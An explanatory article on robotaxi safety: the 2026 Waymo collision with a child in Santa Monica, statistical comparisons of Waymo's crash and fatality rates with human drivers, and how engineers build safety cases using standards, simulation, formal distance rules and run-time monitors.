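At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned onto 24th Street, where a queue of cars stood in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car in the queue, moved towards its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when she came out from behind the SUV. It braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

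The car stopped almost at once and stayed there until a remote agent, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the kerb. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had started moving again before its remote staff connected.

Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

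The comparison is plausible, though limited. If the car and the human driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres and from 17 to 14 mph about 1.3. The human would have started braking 2.3 metres later, a delay of 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. Many drivers would react more slowly than that to a child running out from behind an SUV, so Waymo may even have overestimated how much a human would have slowed.

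But the estimate assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph. NHTSA is instead investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

A slightly lower speed could have made a large difference. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before it hit the girl, so the square of its speed fell by 253 (17² − 6²). The square of 15 is only 225, so a car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped just short of her. Waymo's hypothetical human driver would have slowed only from 17 to 14 mph, a drop of 93 in the square of the speed, but from 10 mph that driver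 would have reached her at less than 3 mph. These estimates leave out the extra time a slower car would have given her to get across, and she had already crossed most of the car's width when it hit her.

It is less clear whether the car broke a speed limit. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The car could have obeyed both limits, because speeding up from 15 to 17 mph within a few metres takes only gentle acceleration. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside the school zone, and NHTSA is checking whether the car kept to the limits. Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion by the end of November 2026.

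Waymo's claim therefore supports the view that its car reacted well once the child appeared, but does not show that 17 mph was a suitable speed. Many human drivers pass schools faster than that, while others slow almost to a stop when children are getting out of cars. A fairer comparison would use the speeds at which careful drivers pass that school at 8:30 a.m.

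## Whether driverless fleets kill fewer people than human drivers

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and researchers outside the company have found this too. Whether the cars also kill fewer people is much harder to establish, because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers. Nearly all the evidence comes from Waymo's fleet, because the company has driven the most driverless miles and is the only one to publish its mileage in enough detail for comparison.

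### What Waymo compares

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five urban areas with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's safety data page. The company multiplies this mileage by a human crash rate to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first three pairs of counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are rough calculations, not Waymo's, and leave out any uncertainty in the human crash rate.

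| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the newest peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and found significantly lower rates of injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and airbag deployments than for human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent interval, 87 to 99 percent). Waymo's later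 data give the same 96 percent. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and rear-end crashes make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes.

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

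They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

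NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

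### Why crash counts are not enough

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it files under NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting rule, the Standing General Order. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was on in the 30 seconds before it. At first, any physical contact qualified. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for property damage closer to the one for police reports, so a fall in reports after that date need not mean that the cars became safer.

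Companies do not have to report their mileage, so crash counts alone cannot give crash rates. If one company has 100 crashes in 100 million miles and another has 50 in 10 million, the second company's crash rate is five times as high. Trends in counts can also mislead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the monthly number of recorded incidents with autonomous vehicles rose slightly, while the number per mile driven in California fell. This is only an illustration, since neither trend was statistically significant and some of the incidents happened outside California.

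Researchers without mileage data can still compare the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven vehicles have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human-driven vehicles, the ratio is one to one. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human-driven ones. But a smaller share does not by itself mean a lower rate, because the share of one kind of crash also falls when other kinds become more frequent.

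The companies' crash descriptions also omit important details. Jang used a language model to classify each crash, based on its description, by whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. In 18 percent of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model wrongly classified the crash as too minor to report because the description did not mention the airbag.

### The insurance institute's count

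Waymo's employees have an interest in a favourable result. The company replies that its methods are peer-reviewed and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, did a separate analysis with a different method.

Teoh and colleagues read the companies' crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They did this instead of estimating how many human crashes the police never hear about. They counted "maybe" as yes, which raises the robotaxis' crash count. By this test, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (interval 60 to 75 percent). The rate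 of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (interval 68 to 89 percent).

The agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. But the evidence is not fully independent, because the institute had to rely on Waymo's mileage and descriptions, and two of its authors had worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such studies.

The results also varied a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the result in San Francisco.

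Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in this gap. Most of the rest is probably because the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's benchmark should match its driving better, but it depends on more modelling.

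A deliberately harsh comparison for Waymo uses its latest injury rate for all its cities, which includes even minor alleged injuries, and the institute's human rate for the four areas it studied, which is not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles and the human rate is 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55 percent lower, so the dispute over the benchmark affects the size of its advantage much more than whether it has one.

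### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). If it does, the usual 95 percent upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance is 5 percent. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 2.996, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

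RAND, an American research institute, did this calculation in 2016 with a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, the distance falls to 250 million miles.

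Waymo has now driven further than that, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, and each one raises its rate of deaths per mile.

| Fatal crashes | Upper bound | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.1 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.7 | 395 million | 215 million |
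| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.3 | 525 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.9 | 646 million | 352 million |

One death therefore adds 145 million miles to the distance needed to beat a rate of 1.2. Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That means the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the next six months. At that pace, another 145 million would take about nine months.

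The national rate counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record usually counts the fatal crashes that its cars were in, so the two are not quite comparable. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national total rises by one, but both drivers have been in a fatal crash. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. The last column of the table uses this rate because it allows a closer comparison.

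At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone, so it probably had no more than three fatal ones. It had at least one, a 2025 pile-up in San Francisco. If that was the only one, Waymo's rate would be significantly lower than the human rate, but with two or three, the difference could be due to chance.

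This estimate is rough because Waymo's mileage now includes Atlanta and later years, and because the company doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report. The estimate still suggests that Waymo's cars are probably in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but one more crash could make the difference statistically insignificant.

The much larger fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence about deaths, because speed or luck often decides whether a crash seriously injures someone or kills them. It is weaker evidence about rare failures that would usually be fatal, such as driving into a road crew on a freeway.

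### In a fatal crash without causing it

The San Francisco pile-up happened on a Sunday evening in January 2025. A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light at 6th and Harrison Streets and pushed another vehicle into the back of an empty, stationary Waymo. A passenger in one of the other cars died, as did a dog. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reports that this was the first fatal US crash in federal records to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat.

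In August 2026, an SUV hit a man crossing Maple Avenue in Dallas outside a crosswalk late on a Friday night and knocked him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. He died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives Waymo's account of its car's movements. The empty car was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected the man 150 feet (46 metres) ahead, stepping into the road on the far side. It slowed in case he crossed its lane, and was going about 5 mph when he hit its left rear side. The SUV had been going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Police said nobody was at fault.

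If Waymo's account is right, its car slowed for a pedestrian who was not yet in its lane and stayed put after the collision, both of which the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had failed to do. Nothing published shows whether the SUV or the second impact caused the fatal injuries.

Removing blameless crashes only from Waymo's record would bias the comparison in its favour, because the human benchmark includes blameless drivers. For example, everyone else waiting in the queue at 6th and Harrison would count as having been in a fatal crash.

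Insurance claims come closer to measuring who caused a crash, because they depend on legal liability. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. This supports the crash figures, although Waymo helped write the study and it misses crashes for which nobody files a claim. Teoh and colleagues judged that a Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 reportable crashes.

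Blame for a rear-end collision is not always obvious, since a robotaxi could provoke one by braking abruptly. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that this is common. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into the back of human-driven cars. The interval runs from a 65 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

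The comparison leaves out other harm. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the police data. If a driver swerves to avoid a stationary robotaxi and hits a tree, Waymo's count excludes the crash. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, any harm to the patient is not counted either.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Streetsblog objects that human drivers are far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding, so a car can beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a fleet "safe". They say it is legitimate to compare a robotaxi either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. Comparing it with actual driving is the right way to estimate how crashes change when robotaxis replace ordinary driving.

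Nobody can directly calculate the injury rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. But if their rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs. The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter little. When Waymo (2024) compared its claims with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety features, its claim rates were 86 percent lower for property damage and 90 percent lower for injuries.

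Another objection is that Waymo chooses easier roads. Both analyses exclude freeways from the human figures, which removes the most obvious mismatch. But 48 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may drive much more on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to kill, or its cars may be particularly good at avoiding crashes on faster ones. Teoh and colleagues did not have the mileage by speed limit needed to tell which. Some evidence suggests that Waymo's driving conditions are harder in one respect, since 41 percent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers'. Waymo's weighting by location accounts for some of these differences but cannot adjust for the time of day.

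Waymo's cars also often travel with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's reportable crashes were empty. In a subset of 167 driverless crashes, Jang found that 28 percent hurt someone, compared with 66 percent of human crashes. When the driverless car had people inside, 44 percent of crashes hurt someone, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap between the driverless and human injury rates in that subset.

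The injury figures therefore overstate how much better Waymo's software drives. They do not necessarily overstate the benefit to the public, since fewer people in cars means fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that they do so 95 percent less often than in human-driven cars. This is a good reply, because empty seats can't explain that difference.

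Empty trips add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or even reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit, but this understates its case. If its injury crash rate is 82 percent lower than that of human drivers, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo's argument does not hold for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, because their robotaxi trips replace no human driving.

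### New software and new roads

Waymo's statistics combine miles driven by many versions of its software. The company says this is normal in vehicle safety research, and that recent miles make up more of the total because the fleet has grown. Both points are fair, but a new release can make the cars drive worse, as the August 2025 update did around school buses.

Mileage is a poor way to detect this for deaths. At its pace in the first half of 2026, the fleet drives about 33 million miles in two months. If a release were used only for those two months and nobody died, the upper bound on its death rate would still be about 9 per 100 million miles, more than seven times the US average. A company will have replaced a version by the time it has enough miles to measure that version's death rate, so confidence in a new release has to come mostly from evidence gathered before it reaches the road.

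Waymo's comparison also doesn't show how safe its cars are in new places. It covers only surface streets because the company has driven few miles on freeways, so it doesn't address California's concerns about freeway construction zones. The June figures cover five urban areas, and Dallas is not one of them.

Teoh and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to new locations or other companies. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that people might have reported to the police, nearly all in 2023, compared with Waymo's 64 over four years. Cruise published too little mileage data for the institute to work out whether its cars were more dangerous than Waymo's or than human drivers.

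## How engineers argue that a driverless vehicle is safe enough

Companies have to decide whether to release a driverless vehicle, or new software for one, before they have driven enough miles to measure how often it kills people. Waymo and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, organise the evidence for that decision as a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

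Safety cases are older than self-driving cars. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) lists oil and gas, aviation, rail, medical devices and nuclear energy among the industries that use them. Some adopted them after a disaster, such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people.

Neither Aurora nor Waymo has published its whole safety case. Aurora has released the top four levels of its claims. Waymo has released its method, one branch of its argument as a worked example, and a paper on the tests that support that branch, so outsiders can follow Waymo's argument further towards the evidence.

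### From the top claim to something testable

Aurora's top-level claim is that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Nobody can test that directly, so Aurora divides it into five narrower claims. Three are that the vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works, when something fails, and when people misuse it or something unavoidable happens. The other two are that the company fixes the safety problems it finds and that it is trustworthy. Engineers keep dividing these claims until each is small enough for one team to support with evidence. For example, part of the claim that Aurora is trustworthy is that it reviews industry standards and documents how it follows them. Beuse and Lieu suggest that the evidence for this might include a library of those standards and a record of how the company conforms to each.

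The claims engineers make depend on how the vehicle is used. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for trucks with an operator on board and almost 500 for trucks without one. The second set omits the claims about hiring and training operators and adds others, such as that the truck can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

Waymo's top goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The phrase comes from the car industry's standards, which define unreasonable risk as risk considered unacceptable in a given context under society's moral concepts. This definition does not set an acceptable level of risk. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN and EU rules use the same idea and take human driving as the baseline.

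To make the goal testable, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, each with a measurable target. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, sort hazards into those built into the vehicle (a blind spot left by the placement of sensors), those in its driving (getting too close to other road users) and those in running the service (a stranger getting into the car's systems). For driving hazards, they then classify each criterion in five ways:

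- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts the dangerous situation or responds to someone else's mistake
- whether the skill under test is obeying traffic law, staying out of dangerous situations or avoiding a crash once in one
- whether the car is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to averages

This classification is useful mainly for finding gaps in a safety case. If no criterion covers dangerous situations that a faulty car causes, for example, the safety case has no evidence about them.

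### One branch, and what would defeat it

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests its software in simulated scenarios where another road user does something dangerous. Waymo compares the outcomes with those of a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road.

| Part of the branch | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Claim | When someone else creates a sudden hazard, the car avoids harm at least as well as the model driver |
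| Argument | This is a reasonable standard, and the tests give credible evidence that the car meets it |
| Evidence | Test results for each group of scenarios and each type of road user |
| Stated limits | The tests cover only hazards that others start, with the car working normally, and give weaker evidence about the most severe crashes |
| A doubt that would defeat it | The simulated car brakes better than the real one |

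Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² on a wet road, but the real one brakes at only 5 m/s². From 20 m/s (72 km/h), the simulated car stops in 25 metres and the real one in 40. If an obstacle is 35 metres away, the simulated car stops in time, but the real one hits it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). The claim could still be true, but this test would no longer support it. Engineers would have to measure braking on wet roads, correct the simulator and run the tests again.

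Even if this branch of the argument is sound, it covers only part of the car's driving. The Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in 2025 were breaking traffic law themselves, so tests of how they respond to other people's mistakes were not designed to reveal the fault. Such tests also don't show whether a car drives slowly enough near a school, which Waymo's comparison left open after the collision in Santa Monica.

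The result of these tests is also an average. Favarò and colleagues accept that averages alone can miss poor performance in a single scenario, and say Waymo uses other methods to judge individual events.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Waymo approves a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies twelve criteria before any major step, including software updates that affect safety, and senior committees review the result. Waymo published this account in mid-2025. Its release of 20 August that year made cars drive past school buses. Either Waymo did not treat the change as affecting safety or its review missed the problem, but nothing published shows which.

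### What each standard covers

No single standard tells a developer how to show that a driverless car is safe. Engineers mostly combine four documents.

| Document | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Electrical and electronic parts that break or malfunction |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Machine learning and other AI in vehicles |
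| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case as a whole |

Under ISO 26262, engineers list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle, such as a loss of braking. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm. The ratings determine how strict the engineering has to be, on a scale from A to D. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 20 hours a day covers about 29 million hours a year, so it would have one such failure every three or four years at that limit.

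The last of the three ratings fits driverless cars badly because it depends on people reacting in time, and an empty car has no driver to react. Favarò and colleagues note that engineers still disagree about whether the car's own reactions should count instead. The cautious choice is to assume that nobody can help, which raises the rating.

ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, would not have been enough in Tempe, where Uber's system logged no sensor faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Engineers using it classify situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The examples here are from Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*.

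| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A broken-down vehicle on the shoulder | Icy roads |
| Unknown | A helicopter landing on the highway, which the truck would probably track and steer round | A lorry carrying wind-turbine blades, if the developers had never thought of one |

Engineers look for unsafe situations they don't yet know about, then either fix the vehicle or keep it away from them. Aurora, for example, does not send its trucks out on icy roads. But knowing about a hazard helps only if the countermeasure works. In Tempe, Uber relied on a safety driver to avoid hitting jaywalkers, and the driver was not paying attention.

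Engineers can estimate how often new kinds of unsafe situation will occur, even though they cannot list them in advance. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events, and 200 of them are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is then about 200 in 10,000, or 2 percent. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It assumes that the roads and traffic stay the same, so it does not apply to a new city. It also counts all new kinds of event equally, although only some of them are dangerous.

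UL 4600 covers the whole safety argument. It gives developers a minimum set of topics to address but lets them choose how to structure the argument. The third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) defines the standard's scope as driving without human supervision. Beuse and Lieu say the standard's writers deliberately left out road tests with a human operator, so Aurora had to write its own claims for those. The Tempe crash happened during a test of this kind.

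### Arguing about a part that nobody programmed

The older standards work best when engineers can write down what a part must do and trace each requirement to a piece of the design. They can't do this with a neural network, which learns from examples. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore adds requirements for training data, for testing the model and for monitoring it after release. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less international agreement than a full standard needs.

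The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) gives engineers a sequence of six stages for this part of the safety case. In the case of a pedestrian detector, they would work through them roughly as follows:

1. Define the detector's job and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn "the car stops for people in its path" into a requirement on the detector, such as recognising them from 50 metres away.
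3. Specify and collect the data, including people at night, crouching, or pushing bicycles away from crosswalks.
4. Train the model and record why they chose that design.
5. Test it on data that they kept out of the training.
6. Install it in the car and check that it still meets the requirement there.

Each stage produces part of the argument as well as evidence for it. The second stage is probably the hardest, because the usual measures of accuracy do not translate directly into safety. Suppose a detector analyses ten images a second and misses a visible pedestrian in 5 percent of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone for a full second would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. In practice, consecutive images are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a person in one will often miss them in the next. If there is one pedestrian in a thousand whom the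 detector misses in every image, that is the rate that matters for safety, and the average over all images can hide it.

AMLAS also works best if the learned component has a clear job. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites a published safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system with a machine-learning component. But the paper is about vision-language-action models, in which one network can turn camera images and text into driving actions. Such a model may have no separate pedestrian detector for engineers to set requirements for. They would then have to test a much larger set of behaviours, those of the whole car.

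### Simulation, test tracks and supervised miles

Simulation is the only practical way to test dangerous situations in large numbers. Aurora replays events that its trucks have recorded, varies the rare ones and builds others from NHTSA's catalogue of crash types. It also recreated fatal crashes from 2018 to 2022 that involved trucks on its route between Dallas and Houston. In 29 of them, Aurora's software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and the company says the software would have prevented all 29.

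If those crashes are representative and the simulations accurate, 29 out of 29 is good evidence that the software would prevent at least 90 percent of such crashes, because software that prevented exactly 90 percent would have just under a 5 percent chance of preventing all 29. But human drivers caused every crash in the set, so it cannot include harm that only software would cause, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

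Another weakness of replays is that recorded road users can't react to the new software. If it brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded cyclist still rides as before, although a real cyclist might have reacted. Engineers can replace recorded road users with simulated ones that react, but then the result depends on how realistic those are. Sensor data is also hard to simulate. Aurora is still developing realistic sensor simulations and takes most of its perception tests from recordings of real roads.

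A test track has real sensors, tyres and weather, and engineers can repeat a scene exactly. Aurora uses tracks to collect data on people lying in the road, whom its trucks almost never encounter on highways. But a team can stage only a limited number of scenes. At 50 a day, testing the ten billion combinations in the first section's example would take more than 500,000 years. Engineers therefore mostly use tracks to check that the simulator is accurate and to test the cases that matter most.

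Supervised miles on public roads expose the vehicle to things that nobody thought to simulate. They also put the public at risk, and when a safety driver takes over, nobody finds out whether the vehicle would have crashed. Aurora replays these moments in simulation to estimate what its software would have done, so this evidence also depends on the simulator. A fall in interventions can mean that the software has improved or that the drivers have started to trust it too much.

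### A following distance with a proof

Tests can cover only a sample of situations, whereas a mathematical proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions. The best-known attempt at such a proof for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, published in 2017 by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology. It consists of rules for keeping a safe distance, giving way and driving where the view is blocked. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

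The rule for following another car assumes the worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, accelerates as hard as it can in the meantime, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance d is the gap that still prevents a collision:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car ahead. The response time is ρ, the acceleration during it is a, the braking of the car behind is b, and the hardest braking of the car ahead is B. (If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.)

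Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², and the cars brake at 4 and 8 m/s².

1. During the response time, the car behind travels 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s.
2. Braking from 21.5 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 57.8 metres.
3. The car ahead stops in 25 metres.
4. The gap must therefore be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

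In this example the car behind is never slower than the car ahead, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. Showing that a gap remains at that point therefore proves that the cars never touch.

The guarantee is only as good as the numbers that go into it. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| What is actually true | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 43 metres |
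| The car ahead is going 15 m/s, but the software has measured 20 | 54 metres |
| The car behind can brake at only 3 m/s² because the road is wet | 62 metres |
| The car behind takes 1 second to respond | 63 metres |

If the road is wet, a car that keeps the 43-metre gap its software calculated hits the car ahead at about 39 km/h, even though the software followed the rule and the proof contains no error.

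Engineers also have to choose the assumed values, which can't be derived mathematically. If they assume that both cars can brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance falls from 43 metres to 14. At 20 m/s, a car takes a little over two seconds to cover 43 metres. Many drivers leave less than that in heavy traffic, so other cars will keep moving into the gap, and each time the robotaxi has to slow down to restore it. Cautious values can therefore make a car obstructive, but less cautious ones leave less protection if the car ahead brakes unusually hard. In 2022 the IEEE, an engineering association, published a standard on the assumptions that such models should use.

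The proof also covers only what happens after the software has identified the object ahead. A car can keep the correct distance from everything its software places in its path and still hit someone whose movements the software has predicted wrongly, as happened in Tempe.

### Monitors that can overrule the planner

Rules like this one can also run inside the car. A planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path. A simpler program, called a run-time monitor, checks the path against fixed rules. If the path breaks a rule, the monitor replaces it with a safe action, such as braking. Engineers can test the monitor or prove it correct much more thoroughly than the planner because the monitor is much smaller.

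Aurora builds rules such as stopping at red lights into its planner as "invariants", and the software learns how to drive within them by observing expert drivers. A separate fault management system monitors the truck's parts and can make it pull over. Once the truck has stopped after a collision, it locks itself in place so that it can't endanger anyone nearby. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a person in San Francisco had no such lock, and the monitor that finally stopped it was built to detect malfunctions, not a person under the car.

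A monitor that relies on the same perception software as the planner has the same blind spots. If that software misses a pedestrian, the planner sends the car toward her and the monitor approves the path. A monitor with its own sensors gives much better protection. Volvo's emergency braking system could have provided that protection in Tempe, but Uber had switched it off.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If a monitor checks the path ten times a second and wrongly rejects one path in a million, each car will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours. With 4,000 cars on the road, that is more than 140 needless stops an hour, some of them in fast traffic. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real hazards. Uber's one-second pause before braking was an extreme version of this compromise.

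### The Nimrod and the search for reassuring evidence

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that competent work on the safety case would have identified the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe.

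Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it did not make clear to its customer that it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified".

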